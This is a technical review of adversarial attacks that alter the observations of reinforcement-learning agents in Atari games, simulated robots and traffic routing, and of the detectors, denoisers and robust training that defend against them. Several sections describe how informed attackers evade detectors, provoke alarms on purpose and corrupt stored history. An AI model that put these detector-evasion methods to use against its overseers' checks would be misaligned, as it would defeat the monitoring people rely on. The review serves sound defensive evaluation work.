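This gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. One detector for small photographs had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of length 2.9, with rejected altered images counted as successes. If that were true, a classifier could reach 75% against changes of length 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Twelve of the fourteen published detectors that Tramèr checked implied a similarly large improvement. He thinks this is mainly because most of them had been tested only against fixed attacks.

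The twelve included feature squeezing, which Lin and colleagues tried on Atari games. The odds-ratio test passed the check because its claims implied a classifier less robust than the best available, but attackers who knew about the test still defeated it. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that a detector works.

### Does the result hold for an agent with memory?

Tramèr's proof covers single inputs with one correct label. The extension to sequences below is informal reasoning and not part of his paper.

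Suppose the attacker can alter only the current observation, and the agent remembers earlier, accurate ones. The proof still works if we hold the memory fixed and replace "correct label" with "acceptable action", even when several actions are acceptable, because every observation within ε of the truth must either raise an alarm or lead to one of them. If the attacker can also alter the remembered observations, we can treat the whole history as one long input and measure the largest change to any number in it.

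The proof also suggests that the agent can respond to an alarm by finding a nearby observation that raises no alarm and taking the action the policy chooses for it. A walking robot would have to search over observations of 48 numbers each within a fiftieth of a second, and the guarantee covers only attacks up to half the size that the detector can handle. Still, the proof shows that a truly robust detector contains enough information for the agent to act well against smaller attacks.

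The result is less discouraging for agents than for image classifiers. It implies that detection is about as hard as robust classification, and nobody knows how to classify images very robustly. An agent with a secure memory may have an easier task. If earlier readings and the robot's own commands determine the knee angle to within 0.01 radians, the agent can often choose a good action without the current reading. Strong results for such a detector wouldn't be suspicious in the way they are for images.

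Detecting an attack late doesn't ensure that the agent can act well. Suppose a coin that should be fair lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Someone is almost certainly interfering, but we can't tell which flips they changed. Similarly, a detector that accumulates evidence over many steps may establish that an attack is under way without giving the agent a way to recover the right action at each step.

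### An informed attack on the curvature detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their curvature detector against two informed attackers. The first used the approach that had defeated the odds-ratio test. The detector still caught between 86% and 99% of altered frames in six Atari games, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The second attacker was more successful. It extended the Carlini–Wagner attack to look for frames that change the agent's action while keeping the detector's score close to normal. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary, static Carlini–Wagner attack at the same false-positive rate.

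| Game | Curvature, static attacker | Curvature, informed attacker | Random-noise version, static | Random-noise version, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 34.6% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 34.8% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% | 64.2% | 35.1% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% | 51.6% | 19.3% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% | 78.5% | 62.1% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% | 49.4% | 32.5% |
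| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% | 11.9% | 9.7% |

Detection fell in every game. In Alien, the share of altered frames that went undetected rose from about one in eighteen to more than half. Against an informed attacker, the detector still did much better than the odds-ratio test.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen see these results as a sign of a fundamental trade-off, in which a change that fools the policy tends to raise the detector's score. They cite their proof about curvature in support, but it doesn't cover this attacker because it assumes the attacker has found the best balance between fooling the policy and staying close to the true frame. An attacker who also tries to lower the detector's score will settle on a different frame, and the proof sets no limit on the curvature there. Their search is better evidence for a trade-off, because the attacks that were harder to detect also changed the agent's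 action less often.

In their search, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen kept only attacks that lost at most 10% of their effect on the agent's performance. Without a limit like this, the search could have settled on harmless changes that no detector would flag. But the results don't cover attackers willing to give up more than 10% of the damage to escape detection.

How much an attacker gains by weakening an attack to avoid detection depends on how the agent responds to an alarm. Suppose that a full-strength altered frame takes one point from the agent if it escapes detection, and that each alarm blocks only the frame that raised it. An attack with 90% of that strength and Seaquest's 38% detection rate takes an average of 0.56 points per altered frame. A hypothetical attack with half the strength and a 5% detection rate takes 0.48, so the weaker attack is slightly worse for the attacker.

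If the first alarm ends the attack for good and detections are independent, the stronger attack gets an average of 1.6 frames past the detector and takes about 1.5 points, while the weaker one gets 19 frames through and takes 9.5. The experiment excluded attacks this weak, so we don't know whether one with such a low detection rate exists.

It also didn't measure how much return the agent would keep. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an attack that evades two other detectors in three Atari games.

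### An informed attack on a detector and denoiser

Xiong and colleagues did measure the return in their 2022 tests of a detector and denoiser. They repeated their four attacks on simulated walkers and runners, adapting them to take both the detector and the denoiser into account. The table shows the change in return relative to the same defended policy under the static version of each attack. PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation.

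| Machine and policy | Opposite attack | Q-function attack | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Attacker with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% |
| Hopper, PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% |
| Walker2d, PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% |
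| Ant, TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% |
| Ant, PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% |
| Humanoid, PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% |

The largest fall was 28%, for the TD3 policy on the four-legged Ant, whose return dropped from 3,516 to about 2,530. With no attacker, it was 5,804. These percentages can make the damage look small because they are measured from returns that the static attack had already lowered. The PPO policy on Walker2d earned 3,980 with no attacker and 1,393 against the static version of the trained attacker. The informed version lowered that by another 16%, to about 1,170, less than a third of the return with no attacker.

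The return was higher under the informed attack than under the static one in 23 of the 40 cases. This is strange because an informed attacker can always fall back on the static attack, so a competent one should never do less damage. The clearest case is Hopper's TD3 policy under the opposite attack, where the return rose from 2,219 to about 3,620. The same defended policy earned 3,506 with no attacker, so the informed attack did essentially no harm.

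Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations. The detector and denoiser both use random numbers, so the attacker can't be sure how they will treat a given observation. The attacker also has to fool the detector and the policy at the same time. Both could plausibly explain why a good attack was hard to find, but they don't show that none exists. An attacker can, for example, average over randomness. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did this when they attacked the random-noise version of their detector, and its detection rate fell in all seven games.

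Xiong and colleagues may also have optimised their attacks poorly. According to their main text, an informed attacker should reduce the error that the detector measures, but the formulas in their appendix increase a closely related error. If the experiments followed the appendix, three of the four attacks may have been triggering the detector instead of evading it. This can't explain every rise in return, because the fourth attacker didn't use those formulas and was trained by reinforcement learning against the complete defence. The return still rose for five of the ten policies under this attack, perhaps because the attacker hadn't trained well enough.

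The 28% fall is therefore better read as a lower bound than an upper bound on the damage an informed attacker can do. The very simple informed search described earlier more than halved the score of one Hopper policy defended by DMBP, the diffusion-based denoiser.

### Harm and detectability

An attacker usually has to do less harm to stay hidden. A false observation does harm by differing from the truth in ways that matter to the policy, and those differences are also evidence for a detector. By the earlier formula, the delay before an alarm is |log α| / D, where D is the average evidence of an attack per step. If the agent accepts one false alarm in 100,000 steps, an attack with D = 1 goes undetected for about 12 steps. With D = 0.001, it goes undetected for about 11,500 steps, which is nearly four minutes for a robot that acts 50 times a second. A real detector would usually take longer.

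Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, include this trade-off when training their detector. Their attacker sends false travel times to a navigation service to cause traffic jams, with no limit on the size of the changes. Larger changes mislead more drivers but are easier to detect. At each step, the detector sees the reported travel times and decides whether to raise an alert. It has to distinguish false reports from the real traffic jams they cause. A correct alert blocks all further false data, and each false alarm carries a fixed penalty.

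In each round, the method trains a new attacker against the best random mixture of the detectors trained so far, and a new detector against the best mixture of attackers. It then adds both to the existing sets and repeats the process. Ideally, this leads to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Eghtesad and colleagues report that their method came close to an equilibrium and that its detector did significantly better than the alternatives they tested. However, the protection depends on how well the method searches for new attackers, and reinforcement learning may miss a strong one.

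Some attacks cannot be detected from observations. If sequences of observations have the same probabilities with and without an attack, a detector is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases, so its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate. More generally, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that false observations can be statistically consistent with the environment and therefore undetectable, although staying consistent limits the harm they can do.

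How much harm an attacker can do without being detected depends on how predictable the environment is. If the agent can forecast a knee angle to within 0.001 radians, a false reading that is consistent with the forecast can hardly differ from the truth. On loose gravel, many different readings may be plausible, so the attacker has more false readings to choose from. Better forecasts therefore limit the damage from undetectable attacks and make other attacks easier to detect.

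The agent can also use information that the attacker lacks. Rani and Franceschetti describe a defence against attackers who replay old sensor recordings, in which the controller adds a small secret signal to its commands. It can then detect a replay because old recordings don't show the signal's effects. But in the standard model of an adversarial observation, the attacker sees the true state, including those effects, and can preserve them while altering the reading. If no detector can find an attack, the agent needs a defence that doesn't depend on detection, such as a policy that already allows for every state within ε of the observation, or a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

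### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker who knows how a system responds to an alarm may want to trigger one. If a robot lies down whenever its detector flags a reading, anyone who can alter the readings can stop it by sending an obviously false one. Each of these alarms counts as a true positive because the reading was altered, so the detector could catch every false reading and the attacker would still succeed in stopping the robot.

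Let U be the largest loss that an attacker can cause without raising an alarm, and R the largest loss that they can cause by raising one. An attacker who knows both will choose the larger, so the agent's worst loss is

max(U, R).

A more sensitive threshold can reduce U, but it doesn't reduce the loss from an unnecessary response. Suppose U is 20 points and R is 60 because the robot responds by lying down. The attacker will provoke the alarm, and making the detector more sensitive won't help. If the robot slows down instead and R falls to 25, so does the worst loss. A mild response that works fairly well may therefore be better than a drastic one that makes the robot completely safe but stops it from doing its job.

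The earlier rule for responding to an alarm can fail here too, because it depends on G, the gain from responding to an altered observation. If an engineer measures G using attacks that try to mislead the policy, G will probably be positive. But if the attacker sets off the alarm to trigger the response, G may be negative, in which case responding isn't justified even when the attack is certain. The engineer needs to measure G against an attacker who can exploit the response.

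None of the experiments described so far measures the return when an attacker provokes alarms on purpose. In the traffic model, a correct alert ends the attack and does no harm itself, so the attacker has no reason to provoke one. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that in practice an alert might make the service ignore reports from untrusted sources or fall back on historical averages. An attacker could benefit from the use of averages on a day with unusual traffic, when they are wrong.

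The response that Tekgul and colleagues tested in Pong would be even easier to exploit, because a game didn't count as lost if AD3, their action-sequence detector, raised an alarm. An attacker who triggered an alarm in every game would have left the defence with no recorded losses, even though the agent never finished a game. Pintor and colleagues' driving test has the same weakness.

Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AD3 could avoid an alarm by altering fewer observations. They expect this to make the attack less effective, but they didn't test how much harm it could still do.

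An attacker could also set off an alarm deliberately, so that control passes to a weaker fallback policy, and then feed that policy false readings prepared in advance. The second search in Xiong and colleagues' work on shields accounted for the fallback, but it left the robot's readings accurate, so it doesn't show what happens when false readings trigger the switch.

### Corrupting the history

A response that estimates the true observation from earlier ones gives the attacker another target. Lin and colleagues recognised in 2017 that an attacker might alter earlier frames so that their system's forecast misleads the policy. They knew of no forecasting network that could produce such a misleading frame, and they expected the extra altered frames to reveal the attack, but they tested neither point.

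Tekgul and colleagues later rebuilt the system and attacked it in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The fast gradient sign method calculates a new change for every input, while the other four attacks reuse patterns they have already calculated. The table gives scores for changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | No defence | Acting on the forecast after an alarm |
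|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Patterns calculated early in each episode | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| Advance patterns, different for each frame in the policy's input | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| Advance pattern, the same for every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| Advance patterns from averaged gradients | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The forecast fully protected the agent from the first attack but gave it almost no protection from two of the others. The size of the changes can't fully explain the difference, because the agent still scored 21.0 against the fast gradient sign method when the limit was five times larger.

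One possible explanation is that the repeated patterns also appeared in the earlier frames, and the forecasting network reproduced part of them. The policy would then choose similar actions from the received frame and the forecast, and the detector would raise no alarm. Tekgul and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they note that the defence also depends on the accuracy of the forecasts and the choice of threshold. Their version of the defence may have been weaker than the original. The defence did better in Freeway, with scores between 20.9 and 25.8 against the four repeated patterns, compared with 32.0 without an attack.

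These attackers didn't adapt to the forecasting network. If an attacker can defeat the defence without accounting for it, an attacker who does account for it should be able to do at least as much damage. Rathbun and colleagues also successfully attacked similar networks in 2026, which makes Lin and colleagues' argument less convincing.

Xiong and colleagues tested an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which could in principle plan over a whole episode and gradually corrupt the memory of the detector and denoiser. The attacker lowered the return by at most 16%, but it may have been poorly trained, and the test didn't measure whether it corrupted the memory.

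Results were more encouraging for the recovery system for drones and rovers by Dash and colleagues. A slow attack could put false values into the system's stored states before triggering an alarm, but the gradual attacks in their test barely reduced its success rate. However, those attacks affected only one sensor, so the vehicle could still check its estimate against accurate readings from the others.

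## How should detection and response be tested, and how do they compare with robust training?

Detection accuracy is a poor guide to how well a defended agent performs. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, the lowest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.82, for detecting the opposite attack on a Hopper policy trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The detector missed almost no altered observations, and its score was low because about three in ten of its alarms were false. The detector for the PPO policy on the four-legged Ant scored above 0.94 against the Q-function attack. Yet the defence restored about 80% of the return that the Hopper policy had lost to the attack, and only about 20% for Ant.

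Part of the problem is what researchers count. Lin and colleagues counted only the altered frames that changed the agent's action, whereas Xiong and colleagues' miss rate includes harmless attacks. Neither count measures lost return, which also depends on when a miss happens and how good the response is.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence against backdoors, reports both an AUROC above 0.90 for its detector in Atari games and the average return over 1,000 rounds in clean and sabotaged conditions. The same measurements would suit defences against altered observations.

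### Separating the sources of loss

If a defended robot still does badly under attack, its detector may be missing false readings, its response may be poor, or false alarms may be interrupting it. Six test runs can separate these causes. The returns in the table are illustrative.

| Attack | Detector | Response to an alarm | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | None | 1,000 |
| Yes | None | None | 200 |
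| No | Real | Real | 980 |
| Yes | Real | Real | 700 |
| Yes | Perfect | Real | 760 |
| Yes | Real | True observation restored | 900 |

The attack lowers the undefended robot's score by 800 points. With no attacker, false alarms lower the defended robot's score by 20 points. Under attack, the defended robot scores 700 points. A perfect detector would add only 60 points, while a perfect repair after each alarm would add 200, so the engineer should improve the response first.

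A perfect detector and a perfect repair together would bring the return back to 1,000, which is 40 points higher than adding their separate gains would give. The extra gain can arise because better detection also makes repair easier. A missed false reading may put the robot into a state that the denoiser repairs badly.

A perfect detector, which flags every altered observation and no clean one, doesn't always give the agent the highest return. If an alteration doesn't change the agent's action, replacing the observation with an imperfect estimate may change the action for the worse. The agent could then get a higher return with a detector that misses only such harmless alterations.

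Restoring the true observation makes sense only when the response is an estimate of that observation. For a response such as braking, the engineer could instead substitute the best action that a simulator search can find. The attacker should also adapt again in each run. Otherwise, a new detector may look good only because the attacker prepared for the old one.

Lin and colleagues ran part of this comparison in 2017. They tested two responses with their own detector, as described earlier, and also tested feature squeezing with random actions and with the filtered frame. They didn't test a perfect detector or a perfect response.

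### The share of lost return recovered

One number summarises how much of the damage a defence undoes:

share recovered = (defended return under attack − undefended return under attack) / (undefended normal return − undefended return under attack).

This measure is 0% if the defence recovers none of the lost return and 100% if it brings the return back to normal. In the illustrative test, the measure is 500/800, or 62.5%.

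For the Hopper policy trained with TD3, the opposite attack lowered the return to 390, and the defence raised it to 2,219. With no attacker, the defended policy earned 3,506, or 97% of the undefended policy's return, which was therefore about 3,614. The defence thus recovered 1,829 of the 3,224 lost to the attack, or 57%. For the Humanoid policy trained with TD3, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered the return from about 5,549 to 585, and the defence raised it to 5,130, recovering 92% of the loss.

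The table applies the formula to all forty of Xiong and colleagues' tests against static attackers.

| Machine and policy | Opposite attack | Q-function attack | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Attacker with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 57% | 89% | 76% | 84% |
| Hopper, PPO | 80% | 115% | 95% | 85% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 82% | 91% | 101% | 96% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 41% | about 240% | 35% | 7% |
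| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 89% | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 72% | 40% | 41% | 54% |
| Ant, TD3 | 56% | 37% | 55% | 80% |
| Ant, PPO | 95% | 20% | 78% | 96% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 86% | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 65% | 75% | 77% | 31% |

The defence recovered a median of 80% of the lost return, which is a strong result, but it recovered less than half in eight cases, seven of which involved PPO policies. In the worst case, a planner's attack cut the Walker2d PPO policy's return from about 4,020 to 1,582, and the defence raised it only to 1,741.

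The figure of about 240% comes from dividing by a small number, the roughly 510 points that the Q-function attack took from the same Walker2d policy. Under that attack, the defended policy happened to earn 4,737 points, more than it earned with no attacker. Researchers should therefore publish the returns along with the share.

### Worst cases, safety and time

An average over several attacks can hide a serious weakness. The defended PPO policy on Ant averaged 4,129 across the four attacks but earned only 1,042 under the worst of them, and an attacker would choose that one.

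Even an agent's lowest measured return covers only the attacks that someone tried. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, attacked a robustly trained Ant policy in six ways. Its return was 4,986 under random noise, 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In their main comparison, they judged each agent by its lowest return against hundreds of attackers.

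Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on finding a good attack. It works for policies that choose from a list of actions:

1. For each action, calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output over every permitted observation.
2. Keep each action whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit.
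3. Among these, take the action that the policy rates lowest on the true observation.
4. Add the reward to the total and repeat until the episode ends.

The result, the *greedy worst-case reward*, can be too pessimistic, because the limits may be loose and include actions that no real attack could cause. It can also be too optimistic, because choosing the worst action at each step may miss a mild mistake that leads to disaster later. Applying it to a defended agent would require similar limits for the detector and the response.

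Returns also differ between episodes, so an average can hide rare failures. If a robot earns 1,000 points in 95 of 100 episodes and none in the other five, its average is 950, but its average in the worst 5% of episodes is zero. Safety violations must be counted separately, since a robot that runs fast and then falls may earn more than one that walks slowly and stays up.

Detection delay should be measured from the first altered observation, and the results should include attacks the detector misses. If they were left out, a detector that immediately catches one attack in ten and misses the rest would have an excellent average delay. Recovery time is measured from the end of the attack until the machine returns to its normal range of speed and posture.

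A defence's computing time matters most on its slowest steps. Suppose a defence takes 5 milliseconds on 99% of steps and 30 milliseconds on the other 1%. Its average is 5.25 milliseconds, but a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds would miss a deadline about once every two seconds.

Two training runs with the same settings can produce agents of very different quality. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. A detector can also depend on the policy that supplied its training data. Guo and Huang therefore tested their backdoor detector on policies that had supplied none of its training data.

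### How robust training works

Robust training needs no detector, threshold or separate response, but its most direct form, adversarial training, often fails. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid while attacking half of the training steps. It earned 234 points with no attacker, compared with 5,271 after ordinary training.

They had more success with a penalty, or *regulariser*, on how far an attacker can shift the action, an idea that comes from their bound described earlier. For a policy that outputs an average action μ with a fixed spread σ in every direction, the training loss gains the term

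κ · Σ over states s of [max over o in B(s) of ‖μ(o) − μ(s)‖² / (2σ²)].

The constant κ sets how much robustness matters compared with reward. Calculating the penalty requires finding the permitted observation that moves the action furthest. A search that starts from the true observation gets stuck because the penalty and its slope are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper limit on how far the action can move. With the noisy search, the humanoid earned 6,624 points with no attacker and 6,074 under the strongest attack they tried. The ordinary policy earned 884 under attack.

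Upper limits can also prove that no permitted change would alter a particular action. The *action certification rate* is the share of actions with such a proof. One robustly trained Pong agent earned the maximum score of 21 with and without an attack, but its certification rate was zero. A good score under attack therefore doesn't prove that a policy is robust, though a policy isn't necessarily weak just because this proof is missing.

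Oikarinen and colleagues' method, RADIAL, uses similar limits but concentrates on mistakes that matter. Suppose a policy estimates that "up" is worth 10 and "down" is worth 6. Over all permitted observations, the estimate for "up" can fall to 8, and the estimate for "down" can rise to 9, so an attacker might make "down" look better. RADIAL measures this overlap, adds a safety margin of half the difference in value, and multiplies the result by the difference:

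(9 − 8 + 2) × 4 = 12.

If "stay" is worth 9.8 and its estimate can rise to 11.8, the overlap is larger, but the penalty is only (11.8 − 8 + 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.78. Confusing two almost equally good actions does little harm, so training puts little weight on preventing it.

Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021. An attacker learns to lower the return of a fixed agent, then the agent learns to withstand the fixed attacker, and the two steps repeat. The most successful agents also had a memory of earlier observations and used the regulariser. Each cell in the table gives the return with no attacker, then the lowest return under attack.

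| Machine | Ordinary PPO | Regulariser | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

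The combination had the best worst-case return on all four machines. Its advantage was large on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its 20-point lead over ATLA with memory on Walker2d is far too small to be meaningful when returns varied by about 1,000 points between episodes. Memory alone didn't help much; an ordinary policy with memory earned −886 under attack on HalfCheetah.

Robustness often lowers the normal return. On HalfCheetah, the regulariser alone roughly halved it, and the combination lowered it by 13%.

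The ranking of robust policies depends on which attacker is used to test them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) trained agents in the same alternating way as ATLA, but with a different learned attacker. Each method's agents outperformed the other's against the attacker they had trained with. ATLA's lead against its own attacker was much smaller than its deficit against the newer one, so the newer agents were more robust overall.

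### Detection and denoising compared with ATLA

Xiong and colleagues compared their defence directly with ATLA. Each cell gives the return with no attacker, the average return under the four attacks, and the lowest return under any of them.

| Machine | ATLA | Detect and denoise, PPO | Detect and denoise, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,220 / 2,192 / 1,761 | 3,201 / 3,001 / 2,615 | 3,506 / 2,912 / 2,219 |
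| Walker2d | 3,819 / 1,988 / 1,430 | 3,980 / 2,414 / 1,393 | 4,712 / 4,411 / 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 / 5,104 / 4,617 | 7,634 / 4,644 / 3,765 | 8,935 / 8,607 / 8,174 |
| Ant | 5,313 / 4,310 / 3,765 | 5,538 / 4,129 / 1,042 | 5,804 / 3,298 / 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 / 3,311 / 2,719 | 4,429 / 2,999 / 1,695 | 5,438 / 4,786 / 4,042 |

Detection with denoising had the higher average return under attack in six of ten cases and the higher worst result in five. Its return without an attack was higher in nine cases and only 19 points lower in the tenth.

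Much of this success may come from the policies rather than the defence. ATLA trains its agents with PPO, while half of the defended policies were trained with TD3. On HalfCheetah, the TD3 policy earned about 9,800 points without any attack or defence, far more than ATLA's agent. Among the PPO policies alone, detection and denoising won two of five comparisons on the average and one of five on the worst attack.

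The attackers also had different amounts of information. A robustly trained policy is its own defence, so an attacker who knows the policy knows the whole defence. The attackers in this comparison didn't know about the detector or the denoiser. If we take the lower of the static and informed results in each of Xiong and colleagues' tests, detection and denoising still wins six comparisons on the average and five on the worst attack. But this is only mild reassurance, because their informed attacks were probably weak, for the reasons given in the previous section.

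ATLA may have had a further disadvantage on Walker2d. Its creators trained it for changes of up to 0.05 per reading, but Xiong and colleagues tested it with changes of up to 0.1. Its normal return in their tests was 3,819, close to the original 3,842, so they probably used the published policy without retraining it for the larger changes.

A fair test would build both defences on the same algorithm, give them the same amount of training, repeat the training several times, and give each attacker full knowledge of the defence it faces. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't favour either method overall. Detection and denoising is better supported than robust training where attacks are rare, because it usually preserves more of the return the agent gets when it isn't attacked.

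The attack rate at which ATLA becomes better than the defended policy depends on the robot. With PPO on HalfCheetah, the defended policy earned 1,340 more points than ATLA with no attacker and 852 fewer under the worst attack, so its average is higher unless attacks occur in more than about 61% of episodes. On Ant, it earned only 225 more points with no attacker and 2,723 fewer under attack, so ATLA becomes better once attacks occur in about 8% of episodes. These figures leave out the damage from a fall. Including it would favour whichever method performs better in the worst case.

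### Combining the two approaches

Engineers can combine the two approaches, using a denoiser to remove most of an attacker's change and a robustly trained policy to tolerate the rest. If the attacker can move each reading by 0.15 but the repaired reading is never off by more than 0.05, the policy needs to be robust only to the smaller error. Training for too much robustness can make a policy perform poorly even without an attacker. With the regulariser at its largest weight, Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent earned only 1,436 points when it wasn't attacked. Engineers should base the error the policy is trained to tolerate on the denoiser's largest errors rather than its average error.

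Xiong and colleagues' optional penalty for the denoiser, described earlier, adapts Zhang and colleagues' regulariser to a policy that nobody wants to retrain.

A robust policy can also serve as the fallback. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary PPO policy scored 960 points more than the best ATLA policy with no attacker, but 5,466 fewer under attack. If one of them had to control a whole episode, the earlier rule for alarms would favour the robust policy once the probability of an attack exceeded about 15%. A false alarm would do limited harm, because the fallback also runs well on clean observations. But switching policies mid-stride might unbalance the robot, a risk that these whole-episode returns don't include.

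### The RoAd-RL benchmark

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) addresses the lack of a common test with a free software library that lets researchers combine any policy, attack and defence. Its benchmark has six agents, trained with three algorithms in two environments, LunarLander and a simulated motorway called Highway. It tests each agent under four attack settings (no attack and three gradient-based attacks) and eight defence settings (including no defence), for a total of 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes.

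The score for each combination is the area under its curve of average return against perturbation budget, from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for the undefended agent with no attack. A score of 1 means normal performance. If an agent's return is 100, 100, 90, 60 and 20 at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, its score is 0.62. The interval from 0.025 to 0.05 is half of the range, so results for large perturbations influence the score most.

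An explicit detector compares each observation with statistics from recent ones and replaces any it flags with the last one it considered clean. Outlier clipping pulls readings that are far from the recent median back towards it. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations. The table includes scores for these three defences under the fast gradient sign method.

| Agent | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
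|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, deep Q-learning | 0.793 | 0.805 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, soft actor-critic | 0.967 | 0.970 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| Highway, deep Q-learning | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway, soft actor-critic | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

In three of these four cases, the detector did far more harm than the attack. The first agent's score was almost the same under all three attacks, between −2.018 and −2.027, so most of the harm must come from the defence. This may be because the detector flags an ordinary descent as unusual. The agent would then keep acting on an old reading while the spacecraft moved, and each new reading would seem more unusual than the last.

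Mohan and colleagues don't report how often the detector raised false alarms, so we can't tell from their results whether the detector or the replacement was bad. Running the same replacement with a perfect detector would settle the question. The results are strong evidence against this simple defence in these two environments, but weak evidence against better detectors and estimates, such as the recurrent networks that Xiong and colleagues used.

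Temporal smoothing had mixed results, although the paper describes it as consistently strong. It raised one LunarLander agent's score from 0.590 to 0.752 under a repeated gradient attack, but it almost halved the score of a motorway agent that the attacks hadn't harmed.

Some comparisons in the benchmark are uninformative because the PPO agent on the motorway scored 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, and the PPO agent in LunarLander was barely better than random. The attack budget, ε, also means different things for different agents. For agents that choose from a list of actions, each reading can change by up to ε. For agents with continuous actions, ε limits the length of the whole change. With the motorway's 25 readings, the first rule allows a change five times as long as the second.

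The attacks in the benchmark target only the policy, not the defence. Mohan and colleagues plan to add robust training to the library, but until they do, it can't be used to compare robust training with detection and response.

### Tests on physical machines

Lin and colleagues left physical tests to future work because applying an attack at every time step is hard in the real world. They also noted that attacks that need many rounds of calculation may be too slow against a robot acting in real time. Dash and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their trials on a real drone and rover, described earlier, by inserting false sensor values through the vehicle's software.

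This is a reasonable way to test a defence because the motors, the ground and the ordinary sensor noise are real. The test can reveal false alarms that a simulator would miss, and it can show whether the robot's own computer finishes each calculation in time. The software still has the original reading, so an engineer can run the tests with a perfect detector and with restored observations on a physical robot too, preferably one in a harness.
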